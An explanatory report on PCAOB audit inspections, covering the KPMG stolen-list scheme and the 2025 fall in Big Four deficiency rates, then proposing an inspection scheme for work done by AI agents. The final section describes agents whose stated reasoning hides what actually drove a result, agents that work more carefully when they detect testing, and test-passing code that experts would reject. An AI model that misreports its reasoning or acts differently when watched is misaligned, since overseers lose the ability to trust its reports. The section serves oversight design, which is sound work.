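The bias grows as the firm gets better at guessing which audits will be inspected. In the example, inspectors choose 48 of the 100 risky audits without regard to which 60 the firm has prepared. If those 60 had included all 48 inspected audits, the published rate would have been about 10%.

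The random selections provide a partial check on whether preparation hides problems, because a firm can't prepare all its files to the same standard. If preparation hid most of the problems in risky audits, those audits would do about as well in inspections as random ones, or better. That may have been so in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, risk-based selections at the six largest firms did much worse than the others, so any preparation didn't remove the difference. Preparation that stays the same from year to year lowers the deficiency rate every year, so preparation can explain a sudden fall only if firms start doing more of it or get better at guessing which audits will be inspected.

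### KPMG and the stolen lists

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how senior people at KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans between 2015 and 2017. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, though the order does not bind the individuals it names.

PCAOB inspectors faulted 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before, and the SEC's accounting staff were critical of the firm. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, the areas inspectors would focus on, and the criteria they used to choose audits.

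On Sweet's first day, his new colleagues asked him about the plans over lunch. He testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's national office for audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days Sweet gave the list to his boss, Thomas Whittle, who forwarded it to Middendorf.

The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to change much, because the firm had already locked all but two of the files. The SEC found no sign that anyone altered them. But Sweet told some partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so they could prepare better answers for the inspectors. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the 2016 selections. Firms are allowed to do this, but KPMG's predictions drew on stolen information, because Sweet passed on what he knew about the PCAOB's criteria.

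The next list came from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who was angry about missing a promotion. On March 28, 2016, he called Cynthia Holder, a friend who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients. Holder told Sweet, who told Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, a partner who specialised in banks.

KPMG had already signed its opinions on all these clients, but it could still edit the files. Auditing standards at the time gave auditors 45 days after releasing an audit report to assemble the final work papers. That period was for administration, since auditors had to finish all necessary tests before releasing the report.

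Middendorf, Whittle and Britt agreed to have a team review the files of seven banks on the list. These banks were among 35 in a KPMG program that monitored audits of loan losses, a frequent source of PCAOB criticism. To hide the purpose, Britt emailed the partners in charge of all 35 audits that the program needed more information. Over the next few weeks, the reviewers proposed changes to the work papers for the seven banks, and the audit teams decided which to make. The changes could make the record look better but could not supply evidence that KPMG had lacked when it signed.

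The 2016 inspection, unlike those of earlier years, produced no comments on KPMG's audits of banks' general loan-loss allowances. Two of the audits whose files Sweet had reviewed impressed PCAOB inspectors so much that they wanted to study what had gone right. Whittle began to worry that, without another list, the deficiencies would return the next year and be hard to explain.

Wada passed on more names in early 2017, including a list of 47 companies that February. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed much more. Sweet asked what to do with the list, and Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". But when Sweet warned one partner that inspectors were coming, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB, whose inspectors had not noticed anything wrong.

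The PCAOB then inspected ten other KPMG bank audits to replace the ones on the leaked list, and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work in six. This is probably the closest thing to an experiment on how far advance notice can distort inspection results. If none of the seven re-reviewed audits had a loan-loss deficiency, chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour only about one time in 60. Advance notice may not explain the whole gap, because the ten banks were different companies and inspectors may have been stricter after learning of the scheme.

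### The penalty and the convictions

KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million in a settlement covering its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Auditors at all levels had shared answers, and some had edited a web address to lower the pass mark, sometimes to below 25%. Some of the shared answers were for training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit.

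Six people faced criminal charges. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. In 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States, Investment Executive reported.

None of these convictions still stands. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case, *Blaszczak*, that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property. King & Spalding reports that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was property either. In December 2023 the appeals court sent Middendorf's and Wada's cases back for dismissal.

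Courts also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty. Holder's were thrown out last, in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). One of her convictions, for conspiring to defraud the SEC, did not depend on the meaning of property. The judge vacated it anyway because he thought it unfair to leave her worse off than the defendants who had gone to trial and won on that charge.

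Middendorf's lawyer said his client had never committed a crime. But the dismissals depended on what counts as property and did not contradict the facts KPMG had admitted. The six still lost the right to appear before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, paid $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme.

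After the case, prosecutors would find it hard to treat the leak of an inspection list as wire fraud, though a person who leaks or uses a stolen list can still lose their career over it.

### Closing the file sooner

KPMG now locks its electronic work papers within two business days of issuing an audit report. The PCAOB has cut its general deadline from 45 days to 14, which would have blocked the 2016 scheme in many cases. If KPMG signed an opinion on February 29, 2016, it could edit the file until April 14, more than two weeks after Wada's call, whereas the new deadline would have been March 14, two weeks before the call.

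An early deadline doesn't help if a firm gets the inspection list while the audit is still in progress, as happened with Wada's list in 2017. The only defence against this is to keep the list secret, and the PCAOB tightened the security of its inspection data after the case.

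## Why the Big Four's rate fell to 8% in 2025

PCAOB inspectors faulted 50 of the 255 Big Four audits they reviewed in 2024, but only 20 of 256 in 2025. The auditors may have done better work, or the inspectors may have judged it more leniently, and either would lower the published rate. The case is a good test of whether outsiders can tell the two explanations apart, because the firms and the regulator were both changing at the time.

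### A regulator under threat

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the proposal before the bill became law in July. That month Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. George Botic, a board member who had once run the inspections program, became acting chair.

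The SEC later replaced every board member except Botic. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by nearly 10% and the chair's pay by 52%, and required a substantial staff reduction. Logothetis and two other new members took office on February 10, 2026, according to Cornerstone Research (2026). The law firm Parker Poe predicted that auditors would see "less harsh inspection results".

Inspectors had finished their 2025 reviews by then, but the new board approved the final reports. Deloitte's and KPMG's reports are dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. The PCAOB (2026) published them together on August 13 without explaining the fall. Political pressure could therefore have affected the inspectors in 2025, the board in 2026, or both.

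### Could it be chance?

EY had the largest fall, from 18 faulted audits out of 64 to three out of 64. To see how often luck would produce this, imagine writing the 128 results on cards, 21 of which say "faulted". Shuffle them and deal 64 to each year. If nothing changed between the years, the chance that 2025 gets three or fewer of the 21 is:

Σ C(64, k) × C(64, 21 − k) / C(128, 21), for k from 0 to 3, ≈ 0.00027

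Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cards from n. The result is about 1 in 3,600.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, made similar calculations for a September 2026 article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He gives odds of 1 in 6,000 for EY, which is close to what a common approximation to the card calculation produces, and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. (An AI model, Claude, did his arithmetic, and he checked it.)

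These odds assume that each audit passes or fails independently. But a firm's audit teams share training, software and guidance, so one bad template can cause deficiencies in several audits in the same year. If that made 64 audits only as informative as 32 independent ones, the odds for EY would shorten to about 1 in 175. EY attracts attention only because its rate fell the most of the four firms, so its odds should shorten again, to about 1 in 45. The combined Big Four figure needs no such correction. With the same allowance for shared causes, its odds are about 1 in 300, so something other than luck almost certainly changed.

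### Different audits, or different clients

Inspectors chose exactly the same mix of risk-based, random and target-team EY audits in 2024 and 2025. The PCAOB reports that 59 of the 64 audits included an opinion on internal controls in each year. Inspectors reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and 42 in 2025, and inventory in 19 and 20. The five areas they reviewed most often add up to 99 reviews in 2024 and 95 in 2025, so they do not seem to have reviewed much less.

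These counts could still hide a move towards easier clients, because the PCAOB doesn't publish how risky it thought each audit was. EY, for example, lost a net 101 public-company clients between January 2023 and June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted as *EY's AuditClean Up* (2025). Dante D'Egidio, who ran EY's audit practice in the Americas, called this "an intentional decision" to speed up improvements. A firm that drops clients with messy accounts will do better in inspections even if its auditors work as before.

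The effect is probably too small to explain EY's result. Bloomberg Government's *EY Shrinks Roster of Audit Clients in Bid to Improve Performance* (2024) puts the net loss in 2023 at 19 and the number of listed clients in January 2024 at 971. That leaves a net loss of about 82 clients, or 8%, that could have affected the change between the two inspections. If, improbably, these clients had accounted for ten of the 64 audits inspected in 2024 and inspectors had faulted all ten, the other 54 audits would have had eight failures. At that rate, EY would have had nine or ten faulted audits in 2025, about three times as many as it did.

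Dropping clients also can't explain why the other three firms' deficiency rates fell in 2025. Over the same period, Deloitte had a net gain of 61 clients, KPMG 43 and PwC nine.

### EY's account of better audits

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which it planned to spread over its fiscal years 2024 to 2027. EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) describes the main changes:

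- Central teams now carry out key procedures on complex matters, such as acquisitions and assets that may have lost value.
- Software guides auditors through the assessment of a client's risks, so that teams do it more consistently.
- Auditors do about 65% of their work on public companies before the client's year-end, which leaves less to finish under deadline pressure.
- The number of US audit staff rose from 11,270 in fiscal 2023 to 13,804 in fiscal 2025, though some of these may be IT specialists whom EY moved into the audit practice.

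EY therefore had more people for fewer clients, which could plausibly have improved its audits. The timing also fits, because EY signed most of the audits inspected in 2025 about a year and a half into the spending plan. Generative AI had little to do with the improvement, since an EY technology executive told CFO Dive that the firm began introducing the technology only in 2026.

The findings give EY's account some support. Inspectors faulted EY's work on business combinations, an area the central teams took on, in five of 13 reviews in 2023, one of seven in 2024 and none of nine in 2025. Most of that improvement came while Williams was still chair. But EY's revenue work improved just as sharply in 2025, from nine faulted audits out of 44 to one out of 42, and EY doesn't mention revenue among its examples of what the central teams do.

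The three EY audits that inspectors faulted in 2025 also had milder problems than the 18 in 2024. The PCAOB cited auditing standards 86 times for the 18, or nearly five times per audit, and six times for the three, or twice per audit. If the PCAOB had only stopped faulting borderline audits, the ones left in Part I.A should have been the worst. Better auditing would explain the pattern more easily, but so would the PCAOB becoming more lenient on every audit. Three audits are also very few to go on.

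EY's rate had been falling by about nine percentage points a year, from 46% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. Another nine-point drop would have taken it to 19%, or 12 faulted audits, in 2025. That pace accounts for about six of the 15 fewer faulted audits that year. Either faster improvement or something else must explain the other nine.

The other three firms' combined rate also fell, from 17% to 9%, a drop that chance would produce less than one time in 50. None of them was recovering from a record as bad as EY's. PwC's *Our focus on audit quality* (2026) reports that more than 97% of the audits and similar engagements in its internal inspections complied in each of the past three years, while its PCAOB deficiency rate halved from 18% to 9%. PwC's reviewers evidently did not see a big change, though they may have missed one because a pass rate that high leaves little room to improve.

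### The case for softer judgement

Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. His main evidence is the dates on the reports. In 2025, the PCAOB dated all of the Big Four's reports February 26 and published them on March 31. In 2026, the dates were spread over nine weeks. New board members might need time to learn the job, but he doubts that this explains why they approved two reports in May and EY's only in late July. He thinks it more likely that EY and PwC challenged their draft findings.

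Kramer thinks the PCAOB's board is more likely than the SEC to have stepped in. If a firm had asked the SEC to review a finding, the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the review, and he found none. He also points out that Logothetis, Logothetis's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and that neither regulator has made clear whether the three stayed out of decisions about EY.

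Kramer admits that this explanation means "piling one speculation on top of another", but he thinks it is even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to massive improvements at all four firms at the same time.

The dates are weaker evidence than he suggests. The PCAOB (2026) dated 12 other firms' reports June 11, one day before PwC's, and in September it posted another report dated July 22, the same date as EY's (PCAOB, 2026). The board may have been approving reports in batches, though that would not explain why EY's report missed the earlier batches.

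A more serious difficulty is that EY knew roughly what its result would be long before the new board arrived. On October 1, 2025, it used the inspectors' written comments to forecast a rate below 10%, which means at most six of the 64 audits. The final number was three, so the count could have fallen by at most three between the forecast and the final report. At least 12 of the total drop of 15 faulted audits had therefore already happened by October, unless EY had left out comments that it expected the PCAOB to withdraw.

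Botic had also announced lower preliminary rates for the six largest firms on September 25. He told Thomson Reuters that the PCAOB was far enough along to be certain that rates would fall again, but not by how much. By the end of the year, he reported a decrease at the other annually inspected firms as well, according to the PCAOB's *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*.

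The new board's members took office after the 2025 inspections, so they could not have affected the inspectors' reviews, but the board has the power to change a draft report. Going Concern, an accounting news site, overlooks this power when it argues that people should wait for next year's reports before suspecting the new board.

The early forecasts don't rule out that inspectors became more lenient. Congress was considering abolishing the PCAOB while they reviewed files, so they may have hesitated to raise arguable points, though no public evidence shows that they did. The PCAOB did become less active in punishing auditors after Williams left. Cornerstone Research counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before her departure and five afterwards, and more than 98% of the year's fines came during her tenure. But this drop doesn't show that inspectors became more lenient, because the board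 decides those cases, while inspectors write the first version of a finding.

### How much softening it would take

The formula for correcting an imperfect test shows that laxer inspectors could produce the whole fall without any change in the audits. Suppose that 27% of audits are deficient, and that inspectors catch only 20% of these (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 98% of the sound ones (their specificity). The observed rate is then:

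0.27 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.02 = 0.069, or about 7%

The table compares this with other invented combinations, starting from one that gives the Big Four's actual rate for 2024.

| Hypothetical case | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27% | 60% | 95% | 20% |
| 2025, only the inspectors change | 27% | 20% | 98% | 7% |
| 2025, only the audits change | 5% | 60% | 95% | 8% |
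| 2025, both change | 18% | 40% | 99% | 8% |

Either explanation alone requires a very large change within a year. Inspectors would have to go from catching three in five deficient audits to one in five, or the firms would have to eliminate about four-fifths of their deficient audits. A combination requires smaller changes. The observed rate would also fall to 8% if the firms cut their deficient audits by a third and inspectors both caught a third fewer of the rest and made fewer false findings.

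More lenient judgement could also have made inspections more accurate. If inspectors wrongly faulted 15% of sound audits in 2024, a true deficiency rate of 11% would have produced the observed 20%. Cutting that error rate to 2% would lower the observed rate to 8%, even if inspectors caught as many bad audits as before. The firms' complaints about excessive findings support this explanation. But it requires two-thirds of the 2024 findings to have been wrong, which is hard to believe because findings go through several layers of review.

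### Other firms under the same inspectors

The PCAOB probably didn't become equally lenient with everyone, because the Big Four's rate fell more sharply than BDO and Grant Thornton's. Ho and Flook report that BDO and Grant Thornton still had rates above 30% in 2025. The two firms' combined rate fell from 54% to 34%, but if it had fallen in the same proportion as the Big Four's, inspectors would have faulted about 12 of their audits instead of 19. The PCAOB also still found faults in two-thirds of the brokerage audits it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax.

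The rate for foreign firms in the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. That is harder to explain if inspectors became more lenient with all firms, because the foreign firms' work would have to have got worse at about the same time.

None of this rules out special treatment for the largest American firms, which is what Kramer fears. However, the group with the biggest proportional fall was the smaller American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, from 52% to 18%. These firms have much less political influence than the Big Four, so favouritism towards the largest firms would not explain their fall. The group is so small, though, that its figure should be treated with caution.

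The rate probably fell because audits improved and inspections became somewhat gentler. EY's improvement began under a stricter board and has plausible causes. Any softening probably happened mainly while inspectors were reviewing the files, because the new board had few EY findings left to remove. The available figures can't show how much each contributed.

### What the PCAOB and the firms have said

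When the PCAOB released the 2024 results in March 2025, it credited its pressure on firms to bring down the high rates that followed the pandemic, its guidance, and its meetings with audit committees. It published a staff report on the 2025 results in October 2026, two months after the Big Four's results. According to Jha, Logothetis said in a statement accompanying the news that the PCAOB was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

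The Center for Audit Quality says the falling rates show that firms are making meaningful progress, but it also says that results may not be directly comparable from year to year. If they aren't, the fall is weak evidence of progress.

PwC expects fewer deficiencies in its 2026 inspection report, and the 2026 edition of EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* predicts that the firm will sustain its 2025 result. Another year of low rates would make luck an even less likely explanation, but the cause could still be better audits or a regulator that had stayed lenient.

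### Evidence that would settle it

Kramer's suspicion would be fairly easy to check by counting, for each firm and year, the audits with a potential Part I.A deficiency in the inspectors' comment forms, in the draft report and in the final report. If the final number for 2025 was far below the number in the comment forms, and the gap was much wider than in 2024, decisions made after the inspectors' reviews would be responsible for the fall in the rate.

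The PCAOB keeps these documents confidential, but a firm may show them to its clients' audit committees. Kramer suggests that the committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and whether the firm requested the change. He thinks Congress could demand the same information, along with the board members' votes and recusals, although no court has decided whether the confidentiality rules would allow it.

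Those records would not show whether inspectors had initially raised fewer points. To find out, the PCAOB could have one group of inspectors conduct blind second reviews of the original files from both years. Reviewing about 130 audits from each year would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 20% and 8%. If the group faulted the 2025 files much less often, the audits, or at least their records, had improved. If it faulted both sets equally often, the original inspectors had probably changed their standard. Most of the files from the 2024 inspection should be available until early 2031, when the seven-year retention period ends.

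The firms' time records would also help test the claim that auditing improved. The claim would be more credible if EY's teams had spent more partner hours on difficult areas or had started testing much earlier. Restatements will take longer to provide useful evidence, because they mostly correct accounts that EY audited before the 2025 inspection. EY reports that 14 of its clients restated their annual accounts in fiscal 2023, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2025, but a fall from 15 to seven or fewer would happen about one time in 15 even with no real change.

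Logothetis's planned redesign of inspections may make later deficiency rates hard to compare with these. Having the same people re-read the old files and judge both years by the same standard would avoid this problem.

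## Using the inspection design to check work delegated to AI

A clinic manager asks an AI agent whether text-message reminders have reduced missed appointments. The agent returns a tidy memo and chart reporting an 18% reduction. The manager can see that the memo answers the question and that the chart matches the text. It is much harder to tell whether the agent lost a third of the records when merging two files, or compared an ordinary month with one that included a long holiday.

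The manager is in much the same position as an audit client. If reminders do work, even a careless analysis will probably find that they do, so the manager won't learn from later events that it was careless. Flaws in code and research can also go unnoticed. A program can run for months before it receives an input that makes it fail, and a literature summary can cite real papers that don't support its claims.

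### Code that passes its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often software fixes that look finished are not acceptable. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests for each proposed fix. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 fixes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests, and to say whether they would accept each one.

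METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem.

The study has a control that PCAOB inspections lack. METR mixed in 47 fixes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers who wrote each fix. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score to expect, so an agent whose fixes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without this control, METR would have reported that maintainers accept only a third to a half of the fixes that pass the tests, and would have blamed the agents for some of the maintainers' inconsistency.

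METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from sampling only 47 human fixes. If the true acceptance rate for human fixes is between 55% and 81%, the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 AI fixes for 27 problems that had failed the tests. They found a valid fix for only one problem. This suggests that the tests seldom reject good work, though with so few cases the true share of problems with a wrongly rejected fix could be nearly a fifth. OpenAI has found that tests in this kind of benchmark can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any correct solution.

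The result shows that passing an automated check can be a poor guide to whether an expert reader will accept the code. It does not show that half of AI code is wrong, because maintainers also reject working code for poor style. The agents had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would revise the fix after hearing the objection. The percentages are also out of date, since the agents used models from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

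### Who inspects, and what record the agent leaves

In a scheme based on PCAOB inspections, reviewers would reopen a sample of tasks that AI agents had finished and check whether each conclusion had enough support when the agent delivered it. A large company could do this for the agents its staff use, and an outside body could do it for agents from several developers and publish the results.

In either case the inspectors should choose the tasks, and nobody with a stake in a good result should be able to cut their funding or end their access. Inside a company, they could report to the board's audit committee instead of the department that bought the agents. An outside body could charge developers a compulsory fee, much as the PCAOB charges public companies. The inspection team would need people who know the subject, such as a statistician for the clinic memo. AI could do much of the reading,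 but a person should decide disputed cases.

An outside body would also need users' permission to read their tasks. Users who agree may have simpler or less sensitive work than those who refuse, so the body should publish the refusal rate.

Auditors write their own work papers, and when a test is missing from them, PCAOB inspectors often have to guess whether anyone did it. An agent's record can be better, because the software that runs the agent can log each file it opens and each command it runs. In the clinic example, the log would show that the merge started with 9,000 records and ended with 6,000. If the agent had tried eight comparisons and reported only the one with the largest drop, the log would show that too.

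For each task, the record should include:

- the user's instructions, with any later changes
- copies of the sources as they stood that day, since web pages and databases change
- the log of commands and results, including abandoned attempts
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the answer as delivered, with a pointer from each main claim to the evidence for it

The system should lock this record as soon as the agent delivers its answer. An automatic lock would have left KPMG's reviewers no time to improve the files of audits on the stolen list. The system could also send the inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole record. If anyone later changed a word, the record would no longer match the code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fingerprint for AI systems.

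### The test, the reply and the published results

The inspector would ask whether the recorded evidence justified the agent's conclusion and the confidence it expressed. If the agent states without qualification that reminders cut missed appointments by 18%, but a third of the records had dropped out unnoticed, the work fails even if the complete data also give 18%. The agent could pass by making the narrower claim that a third of the records did not match and its figure covers only the rest.

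This rule would reward an agent for hedging every answer, much as some auditors may use going concern warnings as a disclaimer. Inspectors should therefore keep a separate count of answers with so many caveats that the user could not act on them.

A gap in the AI's work should count as a deficiency only if it could have changed what a sensible user did next. A rounding error in a footnote belongs on a list of lesser faults, like the one in Part I.B of a PCAOB report.

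After making that judgement, the inspector would check whether the answer was right, usually by having someone redo the task. The judgement comes first because an inspector who already knows that the answer is right will be more forgiving about the evidence. In a sample of 100 ordinary tasks, inspectors might find four unsupported answers, three of them right, and one wrong answer among the 96 with good support. A user would never discover the three answers that were right but unsupported.

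The inspector would send each potential finding to the developer or the team running the agent, who would have perhaps ten working days to reply. They might point to a step in the log that the inspector had missed, or argue that the user had asked for a rough figure. If they re-run the task and confirm the answer, the inspector should record that but keep the finding, as the PCAOB does when an auditor fills a gap after signing. Someone other than the original inspector should make the final decision on each finding.

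The agent can help with the reply by searching the record for evidence. Its explanation of why it did something is less useful because it is new text written after the event. Inspectors could give it no more weight than the PCAOB gives an auditor's oral explanation.

The published results should include:

- the number of tasks completed, inspected and faulted in each risk group, for each version of the model
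- an estimated deficiency rate for all tasks, with its margin of error
- the number of potential findings that inspectors first raised, the number left after replies and the final number
- how many of the faulted answers were wrong
- how often two inspectors disagreed about the same task
- what the publisher left out of the report, and at whose request

### Sampling tasks and weighting the results

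Inspectors will want to check a larger share of the tasks where a mistake would do serious harm, but pooling those with ordinary tasks distorts the estimated overall error rate, as it does in PCAOB inspections. They can avoid this by grouping tasks by the harm a mistake would do, drawing a random sample from each group, and weighting each group's error rate by its share of all tasks.

The sorting needs a rule that the inspectors set in advance. They might call a task high-risk if it involves medical advice, payments above a certain size, or an action that nobody can undo. Suppose that a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks in a quarter and that 10% of them are high-risk:

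| | High-risk | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Tasks inspected | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Deficient tasks found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Rate in the sample | 30% | 4% | 17% |
| Estimated deficient tasks | 300 | 360 | 660 |

The pooled rate of 17% is far too high, because high-risk tasks make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the work. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives:

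0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 4% = 6.6%

Each high-risk task in the sample represents 10 tasks, and each ordinary one represents 90. The ordinary group has a much lower deficiency rate but contains more deficient tasks (360 against 300), so a company that inspected only high-risk tasks would miss more than half of the deficient work.

The standard error of the weighted rate is:

√(0.10² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.90² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

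The true rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 10%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary group. To get the most precise estimate from the same 200 inspections, the inspectors would review 41 high-risk tasks and 159 ordinary ones. The margin of error would shrink only from 3.6 points to 3.1, and they would expect to find about 19 deficient tasks instead of 34. An equal split therefore seems the better choice here.

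If inspectors find no deficiencies, the 95% upper bound on the deficiency rate falls below 5% after 59 random tasks and below 1% after 299, as it does for audits. These bounds assume that inspectors catch every deficiency. If they catch four in five, the bounds rise to about 6% and 1.3%.

All of this depends on a complete list of tasks to draw from. If the list omits tasks that users cancelled in frustration, or work that one agent passed to another, random sampling cannot select them. Brundage's group sees completeness as one of the hardest problems in auditing AI companies too, since a small omission can have large consequences.

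### Doing the task again

An inspector of the clinic memo can have the whole task redone, which a PCAOB inspector almost never can. The two original files still exist, so the inspector can give them to a new agent that has not seen the first answer and compare the results. This might cost a few dollars, while repeating an audit would mean going back to the client's warehouses, records and staff. Redoing the task works less well if it changed something outside the computer; a negotiation with a supplier, for example, can't be rerun.

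Disagreement between two runs does not show which is wrong. They may have used different definitions of a missed appointment. Re-performance is therefore most useful for screening, with people reading the cases where the answers differ.

People also need to read some of the cases where the answers agree, because an AI inspector may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and a second agent built on the same model also gets 100 wrong, with 50 mistakes in common. The two will disagree on roughly 100 tasks, and the first agent will be wrong on half of those. They will agree on about 900, including the 50 shared mistakes. A person who read only the disagreements would therefore miss half of the first agent's errors. Reading a random 50 of the 900 agreements as well would give that person about a 94% chance of finding at least one shared mistake, which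 would show that agreement could not be trusted.

Using another developer's model as the inspector should reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar text may still share errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers August, contains an example of the problem. Its assessment of the risk that Anthropic's Claude models are misaligned includes a review of that assessment by Claude. Such a review may catch slips in the argument, but it is weak evidence on any point where Claude's own flaws would affect its judgement.

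As with audit files, planted errors can show how well an inspector, whether human or AI, detects problems. In a finished task, the planted error could be a deleted step or a swapped data file.

Suppose an AI inspector catches 80% of deficiencies and wrongly faults 2% of sound work. The correction for an imperfect test changes the 30% in the earlier example to 36% and the 4% to 2.6%, for a weighted rate of 5.9%. The total changes only a little, but about half of the findings in the ordinary group would be mistakes. The real detection rate could also be lower than 80%, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

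### One model, many copies of the same mistake

EY's thousands of auditors have different habits and make different mistakes, whereas an AI model has the same habits on every task. If it misreads dates written with the day first, it may do so for every user who writes them that way.

Inspecting many similar tasks therefore adds less information than it appears to. Suppose that inspectors find nothing wrong in 60 tasks, ten from each of six departments that use the agent in a particular way. If results within a department have a correlation of 0.3, a standard approximation gives the number of independent tasks that the sample is worth:

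60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 16

With 16 clean tasks instead of 60, the upper bound on the deficiency rate is about 17%, not 5%. Taking one task from each of 60 departments would be better, if there were that many.

Repeated errors are also easier to fix. Once an inspector has found the date error, the company can search its records for every other task with dates in that format and redo them. An audit firm that learns of a bad test in one audit has to ask other partners whether they did the same, and those partners may be reluctant to check. Inspectors of AI work should count distinct causes as well as deficient tasks, because 30 failures with one cause need a different response from 30 unrelated ones.

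### Reasons that the log leaves out

The log of an agent's actions is more reliable than an auditor's account of what was done, but it may not show what produced the answer. Many models write out their reasoning, and that text can leave out something that influenced them. In the clinic example, the agent might write that it compared six-month periods to allow for the seasons, when it actually chose six months because they gave the best result and the manager had mentioned hoping for good news before a budget meeting.

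An inspector can test this by running the task several times with the remark about the budget and several times without it. If the agent chooses six months much more often with the remark, its stated reason is at best incomplete. Inspectors can't run this test on a human auditor, who can't repeat a decision as if one sentence had been missing from the client's email.

An agent might also work more carefully when it can tell that it is being tested, much as audit firms prepare the files they expect inspectors to choose. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than it believes. Choosing which tasks to inspect only after delivery avoids most of the problem, because those tasks look like any others while the agent is working. A developer could still study past findings and train its next model to avoid those particular faults.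 That would be welcome if the faults actually went away, but it would make old tests less informative, so inspectors would need to keep changing what they look for.

### Results that arrive too late

The PCAOB's 2025 report on EY appeared nearly 19 months after a typical client's year-end, and EY was still recognisably the same firm. A report that late on an AI agent would probably describe a model that few people still used. Even METR's software study, published in March 2026, covered some models well over a year old.

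Inspectors could shorten the delay by publishing results for each model version as they accumulate. If they inspected 20 random tasks a week, they would have 100 results after five weeks and 260 after three months, enough for a useful estimate while the model was still in service. When a new version appeared, they could give it tasks they had already inspected and compare its answers with the old ones. This would give an early indication of the new version's quality within days, provided the developer had not used those tasks in training.

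Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions that each conclusion depends on, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when any of its conditions stops being true. For work delegated to AI, the obvious condition is that the model and its tools have not changed.

Frequent reports would still be hard to compare if inspectors became stricter or more lenient, as they may have done with the Big Four. Whoever runs the scheme could check for this by mixing a few records the inspectors had already inspected into each month's sample, without telling them which they were. If a record failed in March and passed in September, the inspectors had probably become more lenient, or they were inconsistent to begin with.

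### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also re-examined the finished reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models. Like an audit opinion, such a report states a conclusion that outsiders cannot check, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews side by side, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what the exchange with the company had changed, which they can't do with a PCAOB report.

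METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Even so, reviewers who know their work can be vetoed may choose their words more carefully.

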